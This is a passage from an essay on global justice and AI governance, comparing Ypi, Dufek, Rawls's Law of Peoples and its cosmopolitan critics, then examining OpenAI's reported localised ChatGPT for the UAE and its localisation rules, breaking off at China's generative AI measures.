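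Ypi relies on activists, whom she calls a cosmopolitan avant-garde, to start the change. In Nadia's country, they might argue from the majority's own scriptures that faith held under threat is worthless, and win a law that lets assistants explain how people leave the faith. Such a law might well last longer than a rule from San Francisco, which the government could denounce as foreign interference. In a later article, *Justice and morality beyond naïve cosmopolitanism*, Ypi (2010) adds that states help make the principles of global justice determinate, which brings her close to Mikalsen's view.

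Ypi also argues that weak states have a claim against strong ones. She starts from the modest principle that every person should have enough for a decent life. A weak state cannot secure this for its members if stronger states use their advantage to dictate the terms of trade, as she thinks they have done at the World Trade Organization. Power is a positional good, so the value of one state's power depends on how much other states have. She concludes that concern for people in absolute need leads to a demand for equal power between states. If a few governments and companies can set AI norms on their own terms, the same reasoning supports giving weaker states a share in deciding universal norms, as well as the power to adapt models at home.

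Ypi's confidence in states is the weak point of her argument. In *Transforming (but not Transcending) the State System?*, Ulaş observes that citizens mostly expect their state to pursue the national interest, often in competition with others. The abolition of slavery and votes for women are precedents for the activism Ypi describes, but Ulaş replies with a study of activist networks by Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, who found that campaigns do best against legal inequality, or against physical harm with a short, clear chain of causes. Global inequality usually involves neither. A model's refusal to tell a woman about emergency contraception would be a good target for a campaign. It would be much harder to rouse voters abroad over a model that gives slightly worse medical advice in her language because its training data contained little text in that language.

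Ulaş also objects that Ypi's method, if it succeeded, would lead beyond the system of states that she defends. If citizens everywhere came to want global justice, their states could achieve more of it together and would have good reason to form a world federation.

### Dufek's argument for a world state

Dufek thinks that ambitious cosmopolitans are committed to a world state from the start. He distinguishes weak from strong moral cosmopolitanism, as two ends of a scale. At the weak end, people owe strangers little more than not to harm, exploit or rob them. At the strong end, cosmopolitans demand greater equality between persons worldwide, the full list of international human rights, or democratic global institutions as a matter of principle. His argument against combining strong morals with modest institutions runs roughly as follows:

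1. Strong moral cosmopolitanism calls for costly results in every country.
2. Some governments, companies and other powerful actors will refuse to bring these results about.
3. Overcoming their refusal takes an authority that has the last word and the power to enforce it.
4. An authority with that power over the whole world is, in substance, a world state.

One of Dufek's examples is Barry's plan for a global tax on rich people everywhere to benefit poor people everywhere. Barry thought that existing states could collect the money, but outsiders would closely control how governments spent it and might, as a last resort, remove a government and place the country under international trusteeship. Dufek doubts that anything short of a global government could do all this. He is also unconvinced by the European Union as a model of shared power without a state, since its law takes precedence over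 national law and it has a strong central executive.

He argues against dispersed sovereignty with an example from Avery Kolers. One self-governing community decides that private property is an absolute right, while its communist neighbours abolish private property. Both decisions conflict with the equality that cosmopolitans want. If the higher level lets the decisions stand, it gives up the universal standard, but if it overrules them, it has the last word and sovereignty is no longer dispersed.

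Simon Caney has a partial answer. He thinks that above a basic minimum, reasonable people disagree about what justice requires, so global institutions should mediate fairly between rival ideals rather than enforce one. This narrows the world authority's task. Dufek replies that Caney still wants institutions that can levy fines and punish wrongdoers, and that his minimum covers nearly the whole list of human rights.

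Dufek's third premise looks less secure for AI norms than for taxes. A company can apply a rule about answers to all its users by training the model, without police or tax collectors. If the rule sets a minimum level of help, such as accurate information about medicine and religion, a few companies could deliver most of it wherever governments let them operate. But Nadia's government can block the service, however the model is trained. Somebody would also have to raise a lot of money to provide equal quality in every language. Dufek's argument is therefore much stronger against a promise of equal service for everyone, whatever their governments want, than against a minimum offered where governments allow it.

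He thinks cosmopolitans should either admit that they need a world state or lower their moral demands, and he prefers the second. For AI, that would mean giving up strict equality of service and perhaps keeping the minimum.

### Four designs for AI norms

A body is legitimate if it has rightful authority to make its rules. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that research on AI has paid too little attention to legitimacy. Most normative work on AI starts from outcomes, identifying a harm or benefit and looking for rules that would prevent or promote it. They want more work on procedure, including whether the affected public has had a say, directly or through representatives. They treat justice as a matter of who owes what to whom and democracy as a matter of who has power over whom, so a rule can do well on one and badly on the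 other.

In their own account, the existing system is untidy and has no single institution at its centre. According to a Council of Europe inventory that they cite, national authorities launched 154 AI governance initiatives between 2015 and 2021, and international organisations launched 166. Moral and institutional cosmopolitans would want to bring order to this system in different ways, and four simplified designs show where the two disagree.

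The most ambitious design is one global body answerable to persons. The textbook chapter *Political-legal cosmopolitanism* describes a plan by Daniele Archibugi and David Held for a world parliamentary assembly at the United Nations, which would represent people directly, alongside their states. It would start as an advisory body and might later gain powers in defined areas such as human rights. An assembly with authority over AI norms would be close to what institutional cosmopolitans want. Moral cosmopolitans would first ask what it was likely to decide, because a world majority could vote to refuse Nadia, leaving her no other jurisdiction to turn to.

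Archibugi and Held's plan also requires delegates to be freely elected. If Nadia's government does not allow free elections, her country sends no delegates, so people whose own government ignores them have no say in the assembly either. The organisers could let her vote online or reserve seats for exiles, but exiles may want different things from the people who stayed.

A nested system would divide decisions among levels. A Cree community might decide how models handle its sacred stories, Canada how they explain Canadian law, and a world body what every adult may learn about medicine or religion. Moral cosmopolitans can accept this if each decision goes to the level that best serves the individuals affected. Institutional cosmopolitans can accept it too, provided the world body has real authority over its share. Both would still have to agree on who assigns questions to levels. Nadia's government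 will say that leaving a religion is a national matter, and if the world body can overrule that government, Dufek will say that the world body is sovereign.

Under a trusteeship design, states would negotiate AI norms for their members, as a trustee manages property for its owner. A trustee holds power only for someone else's benefit and can lose it by abusing it. This suits a moral cosmopolitan who shares Ypi's confidence in states. But Nadia's trustee is her state, which wants the model to refuse what she asks for, so an institutional cosmopolitan would want a global court that could set aside the state's instructions. Mikalsen warns that once a state's standing depends on its human rights record, powerful states can appoint themselves as judges and use the record as an excuse to intervene. A court with judges from many countries would reduce this danger, but it would still need someone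 to enforce its rulings.

Finally, developers could decide alone within limits set by human rights. Moral and institutional cosmopolitans are most likely to disagree about this design. A moral cosmopolitan who judges institutions by results has no objection in principle if the company treats users equally and any public body would serve them worse. She would want evidence of this, because a company has reasons to neglect languages that bring in little money. An institutional cosmopolitan could accept company rule as a stopgap, or under a global regulator that enforced the limits, but not as a permanent substitute for public authority.

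Human rights would also leave the company a great deal to decide. They may settle whether Nadia can learn how people leave her religion, but not whether the model should help her brother write a sermon against those who do, or whether it should mention the other side when he has not asked. Tallberg and colleagues note that Google and the European Union both say that AI should not reinforce biases. They argue that even when two bodies adopt the same rule, it may matter a great deal for democratic legitimacy which one adopts it and on what grounds it claims the authority to do so. They leave open what those grounds should be. Even a convincing argument that a company's rules are good does not establish the company's authority to adopt them.

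### One vote for each people

States acting as trustees would need a voting rule, and many international bodies give each member one vote. India has about 1.4 billion people and Iceland about 400,000, so if each country had one vote, an Icelander would count for about 3,500 times as much as an Indian. A hundred countries of Iceland's size would together have 40 million people and 100 votes to India's one.

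Cosmopolitans cannot defend giving Iceland and India an equal say by calling the two peoples equals, because in their view peoples matter only through their members. They need a reason that an Indian could accept, knowing that she has a smaller share of the say than an Icelander does.

One reason to give a small people more weight than its share of the population is that its members have far more at stake on some questions. A rule about how models translate Icelandic will affect almost everyone in Iceland and almost nobody in India. If votes went strictly by population, Icelanders could lose to a majority that barely cared about the result. This supports giving Icelanders extra weight on such questions, or letting them adapt the models used in Iceland, but not giving them extra influence over what a model tells Indians about contraception.

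Bargaining power might provide another reason. Ypi's argument suggests that members of weak states need a strong vote to make up for their states' lack of money and influence. That would be a reason to favour Iceland less than its size suggests, because it is rich, and to give more favour to a poor country of 50 million. A cosmopolitan could also accept equal votes to secure an agreement, if small states would otherwise stay out and their members would be worse off. She would then have reason to support a fairer rule as soon as enough states would accept one.

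Institutional cosmopolitans who think that persons have a right to an equal voice in global decisions will accept a smaller say for peoples. They could require a universal AI norm to pass in two chambers, one with one vote per people and the other with seats by population. Small peoples could then block a norm that left out their concerns, but could not impose one on everybody else. This would also make norms easier to block in general, and when a norm fails, the company's existing rule stays in force.

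All these figures apply only if delegates answer to the people they represent. If Nadia's government chooses the delegate without asking her, she cannot infer her own share in the decision from the size of her country's vote.

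## Rawls's toleration of non-liberal peoples and its cosmopolitan critics

In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1999) argued that liberal societies, meaning constitutional democracies whose citizens all have the same basic rights, should accept some non-liberal countries as equals and should not press them to become liberal. These would include a country whose government consults its people but holds no elections, and which has an official religion but does not persecute those who follow another. His view dismayed cosmopolitans, several of whom had built their own theories on his earlier work. If Rawls is right, some peoples are entitled to live by norms that cosmopolitans reject, and they might also be entitled to have the AI models in their countries follow those norms.

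### Why the parties are peoples

As in his theory for a single society, Rawls imagines an agreement behind a veil of ignorance, but here the parties represent whole peoples and choose principles for international relations. He avoids the word "states" because states have traditionally claimed a right to go to war for their interests and to treat their own populations as they like, and he rejects both claims. He describes a liberal people as one that controls its government and whose members feel what John Stuart Mill called "common sympathies". It also has a moral character, meaning that it offers other peoples fair terms and keeps to them as long as the others do. It takes pride in its history, wants to be recognized as an equal, and is ready to give other peoples the same recognition.

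Rawls objects to the worldwide agreement among persons that Beitz and Pogge had proposed, because the parties to it would begin by giving everyone the equal rights of a citizen in a liberal democracy. They would be assuming that no other kind of society is acceptable, and Rawls wants to find out whether that is true.

His own argument has three stages:

1. Members of one liberal society, which Rawls again treats as closed, choose principles of justice for it.
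2. Representatives of liberal peoples choose principles for relations between peoples. They know that they represent liberal societies, but not how large, strong, populous or rich in resources these are.
3. Representatives of decent non-liberal peoples consider the same question separately and, Rawls argues, choose the same principles.

The principles are familiar from international law. Peoples are free, independent and equal. They should keep treaties, stay out of one another's affairs, fight only in self-defence and with restraint, honour human rights, and help peoples whose circumstances prevent them from having a just or decent government. No representative would agree to maximise the world's total welfare, because her own people might then have to accept losses so that others could gain more.

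Decent peoples can accept these principles because they have no wish to conquer anyone, care about their members' human rights and want to stay independent. Their individual members never meet behind a veil of ignorance to choose principles for their own society, since Rawls regards that kind of agreement as a liberal idea. *International Toleration* (Tan 2005) explains that Rawls has liberal and decent peoples meet separately to show that liberal peoples did not tailor their principles to suit anyone else. If they had all met together, the result might have been a bargain struck to keep the peace.

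### The tests of decency

Rawls calls his main example of such a society a decent hierarchical people. It pursues its aims through trade and diplomacy and leaves other societies' political order alone. Its law secures basic human rights for everyone and imposes duties that members can recognise as moral duties, not merely as orders backed by force. Judges and officials must sincerely and reasonably believe that the law serves a common good that includes everybody's basic interests. A judge could not reasonably believe this if the state were systematically violating people's rights.

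Members of a decent hierarchical people take part in politics through groups. Everyone belongs to a group, and each group has a representative body that includes some of its members. Rawls calls this arrangement a decent consultation hierarchy. The rulers make the final decision, but they must consult every group and weigh its views. Members can object, and officials must answer the objection on its merits rather than dismiss the objectors as incompetent. Members who find the answer unsatisfactory can explain why, and officials then owe them a fuller one.

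Rawls suggests that such a society might prefer this to elections because it agrees with the German philosopher Hegel, who disliked giving votes to isolated individuals. On this view, people who vote as individuals tend to think of their private economic interests, while a group's representatives consider the community's wider interests.

Rawls's list of human rights is short. It covers life, including security and the means of subsistence, freedom from slavery and forced occupation, personal property, and the right to have like cases treated alike. It also includes enough liberty of conscience to secure freedom of religion and thought, though not necessarily equal liberty for all. An official religion may have privileges, provided that nobody persecutes the others and that the state helps people who want to emigrate. The list omits equal political rights and freedom of speech. In a footnote,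 Rawls says that Articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration may count as human rights in his sense, depending on interpretation. That range stops short of Article 19, which protects freedom of expression and the freedom to seek and receive information. Much of what AI norms govern therefore falls just outside the rights that Rawls requires.

To show that such a society is conceivable, Rawls describes an imaginary Muslim country called Kazanistan. Only Muslims can hold its highest political and judicial offices. People of other faiths practise their religion without fear, have a flourishing cultural life and can rise to senior command in the army. Its theologians interpret jihad as a spiritual struggle, and its rulers have not sought an empire. Dissent has led to important reforms to women's rights, after judges agreed that the old rules conflicted with the country's own idea of the common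 good.

Rawls does not think Kazanistan is fully just, but he thinks something like it is the best the world can realistically hope for. He points to the Ottoman Empire's toleration of Christians and Jews as a precedent. Tan doubts that any real country fully qualifies, though he mentions the constitutions of Jordan, Malaysia and Singapore among those that come close.

Unlike Kazanistan, Nadia's country would almost certainly fail Rawls's tests, so its government cannot appeal to his theory to defend the refusal she gets. Its law against leaving the faith conflicts with Article 18, which is within the range Rawls includes, and a decent government has to answer dissenters rather than punish them. Peoples that would pass his tests are harder cases for cosmopolitans.

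### What toleration asks of liberal peoples

For Rawls, tolerating a people means recognising it as an equal member of international society and not pressing it to become liberal. This rules out economic and diplomatic sanctions as well as military ones. A liberal government should not even pay a decent people to become more liberal, although private citizens may raise money for that purpose. How much governments may criticise is less clear. Macedo (2004), in *What Self-Governing Peoples Owe to One Another*, takes Rawls to exclude official criticism, but Rawls also writes that liberal peoples have the right to raise critical objections.

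Rawls's main reason for toleration is the value of mutual respect. If liberal peoples treat a decent people as inferior, they may wound its members' self-respect and cause lasting resentment. Rawls also thinks that being attached to one's own culture and taking part in its public life is normally good. He expects that a decent people is more likely to reform if others respect it. In his view, liberals who are confident in their institutions should trust other peoples to see the advantages of those institutions in time.

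Some readers find it odd for a people to claim equality with other peoples while denying full equality to its own members. Rawls answers that a government can consult the Catholic and Congregational churches as equals, although only the Catholic Church is hierarchical. The example shows that equal treatment of groups does not always depend on equality within them. But a Catholic who rejects the hierarchy can leave the Church without leaving her country, so she keeps her home, her vote and her access to the courts.

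### Tan on dissenters

That difference lies behind Tan's best-known objection. In *Liberal toleration in Rawls's Law of Peoples*, Tan (1998) responded to a 1993 essay that Rawls later expanded into the book. Rawls had compared non-liberal societies with the non-liberal beliefs that citizens of a liberal society may hold. Tan replied that the comparison overlooks important differences, and thought the mistake came from a deeper flaw in Rawls's idea of toleration.

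Tan develops the argument in a 2005 article. A liberal state tolerates a religion whose teachings require wives to obey their husbands, but it does not base its constitution on that religion. When liberal peoples tolerate Kazanistan, however, they accept a non-liberal constitution. Tan thinks consistent liberals have to oppose rival political systems abroad as they do at home.

Dissenters suffer from the inconsistency because they live under the power of the state they disagree with. Tan imagines a woman who objects to women's inferior political position. Her society lets her complain only through the men who head households or through religious leaders, so the hierarchy controls the procedure for complaining about it. Rawls does suggest giving women most of the seats on the relevant body where women have been oppressed, but he offers this as a possible remedy for human rights violations.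 A people could deny women an equal political role without violating any right on his short list.

The right to emigrate is supposed to protect her, but leaving a country usually means leaving family, friends and a language, and no other country has to let her in. Tan had already called a right to emigrate without a right to immigrate "a facile right". Refugee law is little help, because it protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution, and a decent people by definition doesn't persecute its members.

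Rawls anticipated part of this objection, that a right to emigrate is of no use without a country willing to admit the emigrant. He points out that the right to marry also requires a willing partner, and nobody thinks it pointless for that reason. The comparison is weak because someone whom no country will admit stays under the government she wanted to leave, which is worse than staying single.

Rawls's defenders have better replies that do not depend on emigration. In a 2012 article on Rawls, Thomas Porter argues that toleration at home and toleration abroad follow from the same principle, which is that liberals owe a justification to non-liberals who are willing to keep to fair terms, as decent peoples are. *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples*, which cites Porter, adds that every state uses its power to limit some differences among its people, so calling a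 particular use of power oppressive presupposes a standard of justice. A critic who applies the liberal standard to Kazanistan has assumed that every society ought to be liberal.

These arguments help to clear Rawls of inconsistency, but they do not answer Tan's dissenter. The justification Porter has in mind is addressed to her people's representatives, and she may reject it for the same reasons she rejects those representatives. She can also call her treatment unfair without assuming that every society must adopt a liberal constitution in full.

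Macedo offers her more, because he makes respect for a people depend on how it treats dissenters. He defends Rawls by appealing to the value of collective self-government, not to cultural difference. He thinks a people deserves full respect only if all its groups can speak for themselves and those in power take them seriously. If such a people goes wrong, he thinks, the mistake belongs to its own members. He adds that women in traditional societies often want more power without giving up their membership, and may prefer gradual compromise to outside pressure. Some women do prefer this, but it does not follow that the others should have no outside help.

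Tan distinguishes judging a government from enforcing that judgement, and thinks force would rarely be justified for the sake of liberal rights alone. He favours open debate, educational exchange and trade incentives. In practice, he and Macedo therefore disagree about whether liberal governments and international bodies may use peaceful pressure on behalf of dissenters in a decent society.

### Pogge and Beitz on what liberals would demand

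Only liberal peoples are present at the second stage of Rawls's argument, and all of them already accept free speech, equal votes and equal religious liberty. Pogge asked in 1994, in a passage that Tan quotes, why their delegates would not want to add such rights to Rawls's list. If they did, Kazanistan could not accept the principles and would not qualify as a member in good standing. Beitz made a related criticism in 2000, that Rawls assumed decent peoples should be tolerated and fitted his theory to that assumption, when he should have used the theory to work out whom to tolerate.

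Samuel Freeman replies that the delegates are only looking after justice in their own societies, whose members already have these rights. They have reason to require every society to respect basic human rights, because governments that violate them tend to endanger other countries too, but they have no similar reason to require elections in Kazanistan.

*Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples* adds that a longer list would constrain even liberal peoples. If they all wrote Rawls's difference principle into international law, the voters of one country would not be free to stop giving priority to the worst-off later. Free speech raises a similar problem. A country that suffers repeated terrorist attacks might decide to restrict speech in support of terrorists, and the paper suggests that its own citizens should have the final word. Liberal peoples thus have a reason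 to keep the list short even if no decent peoples exist.

This is a good answer to the suspicion that Rawls rigged the agreement. But liberal peoples also protect their members from slavery and torture at home, so if domestic protection made international protection unnecessary, those rights would come off the list too. Freeman keeps them on it because abusive governments are dangerous to their neighbours. The case for protecting a torture victim then depends on a risk to foreigners, which is not the main reason torturing her is wrong.

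Pogge and Beitz also wanted international principles to limit inequality. Rawls accepts a duty to help poor peoples until they can govern themselves decently, but no further redistribution. He imagines two equally rich countries. One decides to industrialise and save, while the other prefers a more leisurely life. Decades later the first is twice as rich, and he thinks it would be wrong to tax it to benefit the second. The example is persuasive if each country counts as a single agent living with its own choice, but a cosmopolitan will point out that a child born in the second country had no part in the decision.

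### Kuper's alternative of an agreement among persons

Freeman's reply works only if the delegates represent peoples, and Tan answers that they should represent persons. Andrew Kuper had already argued for this in a 2000 article whose subtitle calls for moving from the law of peoples to a "Cosmopolitan Law of Persons". The underlying complaint is that a liberal theory should start from the interests of persons, not those of the groups they happen to belong to.

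Behind a worldwide veil of ignorance, a person does not know whether she will be a Muslim judge in Kazanistan or a Christian lawyer who can never hold the highest judicial office. Tan thinks such a person would want liberal rights everywhere, because all persons have an interest in being free to form and revise their own idea of a good life.

Rawls would repeat that this agreement treats everyone as a liberal citizen from the start. *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples* offers a more promising argument, which accepts that only persons matter in the end. A group's right to govern itself can rest entirely on what self-government does for its members, without treating the group as a person in its own right. Rawls says little about people's interest in self-government in his domestic theory because he assumed a closed society, in which no outsider could threaten it.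 Once he drops that assumption, he can count self-government among the things citizens care about.

On this account, persons behind the veil would care both about individual rights and about living in a people that runs its own affairs, but the paper leaves open how they would weigh the two. In Kazanistan, the Christian lawyer loses a great deal because she is barred from high office. Her Muslim neighbours would lose something if outsiders made them lift the ban, but they would still govern their country together with her. Kuper's approach seems to favour the lawyer on that issue. It might favour the people on other issues, such as whether public schools teach religion or which days are holidays.

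### Herr on faith and human rights

Tan assumes that everyone has a strong interest in being able to revise their idea of a good life. Herr (2022) argues in *Overlapping consensus view of human rights* that many people in decent societies see themselves first as responsible members of a moral community. Critics suspect that such people, especially the women, have been indoctrinated. Herr quotes Allen Buchanan's 2004 remark that Rawls's standards would permit some of the severe inequalities reported in Taliban society, and that women might put up with them because of their upbringing.

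Herr answers him with studies of Islamist women in Egypt and Morocco. In Egypt, women who teach Islam to other women have held public meetings in mosques for the first time in the country's history. They cultivate virtues such as modesty and humility, which many Western feminists distrust, and see this discipline as the way to become the people they want to be. In Morocco, Islamist women opposed a 1992 feminist campaign against the country's religious family law. But they also argued from the Quran that women are equal members of the faith and belong in public life.

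These women are clearly thinking for themselves. But a movement that teaches in mosques is an association a woman can leave, and liberal states already tolerate such associations. We can learn little from willing members about women who reject the doctrine and live in a state that has made it law. Tan's distinction between a belief and a government therefore still holds.

Herr also argues that liberal and decent peoples can reach an overlapping consensus on the list of human rights, meaning that they accept the same principles for different moral or religious reasons. This is her reconstruction of Rawls, who uses the idea for citizens of one society and doesn't explicitly extend it to agreement among peoples. Liberals can accept the short list as part of their own longer one. Muslims can accept it because the Quran describes human beings as God's deputies on earth and honours their intellect.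 The scholar Khaled Abou El Fadl, on whom she relies, finds a basis for individual rights in the interests that classical jurists protected, which include religion, life, intellect and property.

Herr grants that this takes reinterpretation, because Islamic law as states have applied it has often condoned violations. She also reports the philosopher Peter Jones's objection that whatever all the world's doctrines share will be too meagre to be worth having. She answers that the consensus need only include peoples that meet a certain standard, and that others can enforce the result against governments that commit serious abuses. David Miller objects that such a consensus will leave out rights based on personal autonomy. Herr agrees but does not consider this a weakness. Cosmopolitans do, since those are the rights that a dissenter in Kazanistan is most likely to need.

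### Buchanan on self-contained states

Buchanan's earlier article on Rawls, from 2000, makes two criticisms that Macedo discusses. Like Tan, Buchanan charges that Rawls neglects dissenting individuals and minorities. He also accuses Rawls of writing rules for a "vanished Westphalian world" of self-contained sovereign states, named after the 1648 peace treaties. Trade rules, foreign investment and international law now greatly affect how well people live. If so, a country's wealth and way of life don't result only from its own decisions.

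One of Macedo's examples helps the critics' case. English is becoming the world's common language, which benefits everyone to some degree, but native speakers benefit without the effort of learning it. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs concludes that native speakers owe the others compensation.

Even so, Macedo thinks Buchanan exaggerates how much has changed. Peoples still make the laws on property, taxes, crime and family life, and they deal with most international bodies through their states. Borders matter because they mark who governs together, even if they are historical accidents. Americans take responsibility for Mississippi in a way they do not for Ontario. Macedo finds it unreasonable to make people responsible for the welfare of others whom they have no part in governing.

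Rawls's theory also relies less on the assumption of a closed society than Buchanan's phrase suggests. Rawls needs the assumption at the first stage, when one society chooses its own principles. Later he has peoples agree on fair standards of trade, and says they must correct any unjustified effects of the organisations they set up together. Macedo adds that countries that have profited from colonial rule or unfair trade owe more than the eight principles require. Macedo's reply is strongest for matters that states still control, such as taxes and courts, and weaker where a foreign organisation deals with people directly.

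### Whether developers should tolerate decent peoples

Suppose an international agreement required AI developers to respect a decent people's norms in its own country. After consulting every group, Kazanistan decides that assistants may help citizens write to the body that represents their group, but may not help them write public appeals against the constitution. Daria, a Christian teacher, wants the highest offices opened to non-Muslims, but her group's representatives think a campaign would be unwise. The assistant drafts her a letter to the representatives but declines to write a leaflet. Kazanistan's rule probably passes Rawls's tests, because he lets a decent people require dissent to stay within the framework of its own idea of the common good, and his list of human rights does not include freedom of speech.

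Tan's objection applies to the agreement almost unchanged, since Daria has to take her complaint to the people she is complaining about. If the rule binds only one company, she can switch to another company's assistant, which is far easier than emigrating. But if it binds every developer, she may have to leave the country to get help with her leaflet.

Pogge and Beitz's criticism is harder to answer when applied to AI norms. Freeman could say that liberal peoples need not write free speech into international principles because their own constitutions protect it. But no country's constitution protects Daria's leaflet, so if developers leave help with leaflets like hers out of their universal norms, she has no other claim to it. The point about self-determination still holds, however, because a universal norm would take the decision away from Kazanistan.

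Following Kuper, we might ask what each person stands to lose. Daria loses help with something that matters to her. Her Muslim neighbours need not read the leaflet, though they may reasonably care what kind of public life they share. Someone who did not know which of them she would be might readily accept a local rule on how assistants refer to the Prophet, but would have more reason to reject a rule on what assistants help Daria write. Buchanan's charge that Rawls treats states as self-contained also has more force here. Kazanistan's groups may have debated the rule, but they did not build the model, and Daria uses a foreign company's product without going through her state.

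It matters that the agreement addresses companies, because in Rawls's theory toleration is a duty of liberal peoples in their foreign policy, and private persons may support liberal reform abroad. A private company could apparently help Daria with her leaflet without wronging Kazanistan, unless a liberal government were using the company for that purpose. Kazanistan could regulate or block the service on its own territory, and liberal governments should not punish it for doing so. Toleration thus protects Kazanistan's power to make the rule but does not entitle it to the company's services on its own terms.

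Tan thinks this permission for private persons is beside the point, because toleration concerns which background institutions the world should have. If Kazanistan's schools, clinics and offices came to depend on a few models, the companies behind them would look less like private campaigners and more like background institutions. That would make the dispute more important but wouldn't settle it, because a follower of Rawls could conclude that the companies now had a duty to tolerate Kazanistan, while Tan could conclude that they had a duty to secure Daria's liberal rights.

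The agreement also requires more than toleration. France can tolerate Kazanistan by recognising it and leaving it alone, without lending it officials to enforce its rules on dissent. Under the agreement, a developer must make its own model turn Daria away. The developer might answer that every foreign business obeys local law and can leave if it objects. But if it leaves, Daria also loses the assistant's help with planning lessons and understanding her medical results.

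Somebody would have to decide which real peoples are decent. A developer that wants to enter a rich market, such as the one for an Emirati version of ChatGPT, has a motive to judge generously. Macedo warns that authoritarian leaders find it convenient to speak for their people's culture, and cites Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew as an example. By Macedo's standard, a developer would need evidence that women and minorities can speak for themselves and get serious answers from their rulers, not just an assurance from the ministry that signs the contract.

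## A test case: chatbots adapted for non-liberal states

In February 2026, the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI was building a version of ChatGPT tuned for the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven monarchies where most residents are foreign nationals. OpenAI's partner was G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president.

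### What OpenAI and G42 were building

The story's sources carry unequal weight. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, cites OpenAI officials as saying that the new version was for the UAE government's use. People he describes only as familiar with the matter told him that it would accommodate the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions. One unnamed person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would express a political line consistent with the monarchy's. This is a second-hand account of what one side wanted, and Albergotti does not report that OpenAI had agreed to it.

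OpenAI would also keep offering the global version of ChatGPT in the UAE. It would work much as it does elsewhere, but where Emirati law prohibits certain content, OpenAI planned to follow the law and tell users that a restriction applied. Albergotti gives the example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where someone who asks about gay rights might be told that the request breaks local law. An Emirati civil servant could therefore use one version of ChatGPT at work and another on her phone.

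By early December 2026, there was still no public report that OpenAI had delivered the government version. The company signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi on 2 November, but the state news agency's account, carried in Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), does not mention a localised ChatGPT. Two of the agreements concern the state oil company and a sovereign investment fund. A third covers a project to make government regulations readable by AI systems.

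Under this project, OpenAI's models help officials check applications for permits and certificates (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision. Abu Dhabi calls this a step towards the world's first "AI-native" government, but so far there is only one pilot, on food imports (Free Press Journal, 2026, *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*). Even a strict cosmopolitan can accept a model that applies Emirati food rules to rice shipped to Dubai.

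The remaining agreement is more relevant. It is a five-year plan to spread OpenAI's technology through government, business and education in the UAE, together with Inception42, a G42 subsidiary. It would be an obvious route for an adapted ChatGPT to reach ministries and schools. *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) reports a senior Abu Dhabi official's remark that the partnership began early in the year, when Semafor's story also appeared. The timing suggests a connection, but the two could easily be separate projects.

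### OpenAI's rules for local versions

In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme that helps governments build data centres and offers their citizens a customised ChatGPT. In *Introducing OpenAI for Countries*, OpenAI (2025) described the aim as spreading "democratic AI", which it said includes preventing governments from using AI to amass control. OpenAI also used the phrase "democratic values" in *Introducing Stargate UAE*, which announced a data-centre project with G42 in Abu Dhabi. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* noted that how far the company would be willing to customise ChatGPT remained a big open question.

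OpenAI gave its answer in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), published on the day Semafor's story came out. It begins with red lines that apply wherever anyone uses OpenAI's models, including under government contracts. The company will not allow its models to enable severe harms such as violence, persecution or mass surveillance. Nor will it allow anyone to use them to manipulate people, exclude people on a large scale, or erode participation in civic processes. It also commits to protecting users' privacy.

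Stricter rules cover products that OpenAI offers directly to the public, such as the ordinary ChatGPT. A local version of these products may differ from the global one in language and tone, but it must give the same facts with the same balance. If the law requires OpenAI to omit something, the model must tell the user in the same answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. It must also point out anything that OpenAI has added.

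The line between tone and balance is hard to draw. In 2011, 133 Emiratis petitioned their president for a fully elected parliament with real legislative powers. Two years later a court convicted 69 people, including some of the petitioners, of plotting to overthrow the government. A chatbot could describe these people as convicted plotters or as campaigners for reform. Someone could defend either phrase as accurate and call the choice a matter of tone, but each would give a student who knew nothing about the trial a very different idea of it.

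The law is a larger problem for the rule requiring balance. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) writes that localisation should never override any principle above the lowest level of authority, "except as it relates to legal compliance". Objectivity is above that level, so the exception covers it. If a law required a slanted answer, OpenAI could apparently supply one and still follow its Spec, though it promises to be open about significant changes it makes because of local laws. The February post restates the rule on localisation without the exception, although it mentions legally required omissions.

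Later editions have not obviously narrowed the exception. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026 that mostly concerned teenage users, and list no change to localisation. Mowshowitz found that the October 2026 edition puts more emphasis on obeying applicable law, which if anything makes a legal exception more important.

The principle that no topic is off limits has even less protection, because it belongs to the lowest level. OpenAI illustrates it with a question about Tiananmen Square. A good answer describes the 1989 massacre and mentions that China censors discussion of it, while a bad one talks about the square's cultural significance instead. If a local version changed the subject like this, it might still break the rule on objectivity, but it is less clear that openly declining to discuss the 2013 trial would.

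The stricter rules may not apply to the version that Semafor described. OpenAI encourages, but does not require, outside developers and organisations that buy ChatGPT for their staff to follow the rules for its public products. A ministry that gave its officials an adapted ChatGPT would seem to be in the same position as any other organisation. The red lines would still apply to it, but telling civil servants that their rulers are wise probably would not count as manipulation under them, since ministries have long told their staff such things.

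In March 2026, OpenAI also promised never to use system messages, the written instructions it adds to a conversation, to compromise objectivity on purpose in products such as ChatGPT. This promise, too, would allow a political slant if OpenAI trained it into the model instead. According to Albergotti, the company adapts ChatGPT to local markets through post-training.

### A state that writes values into law

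China shows how much the legal exception could permit. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers and users to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The measures also ban content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or damages the country's image. They apply to all services offered to the public in mainland China, including those from foreign companies.

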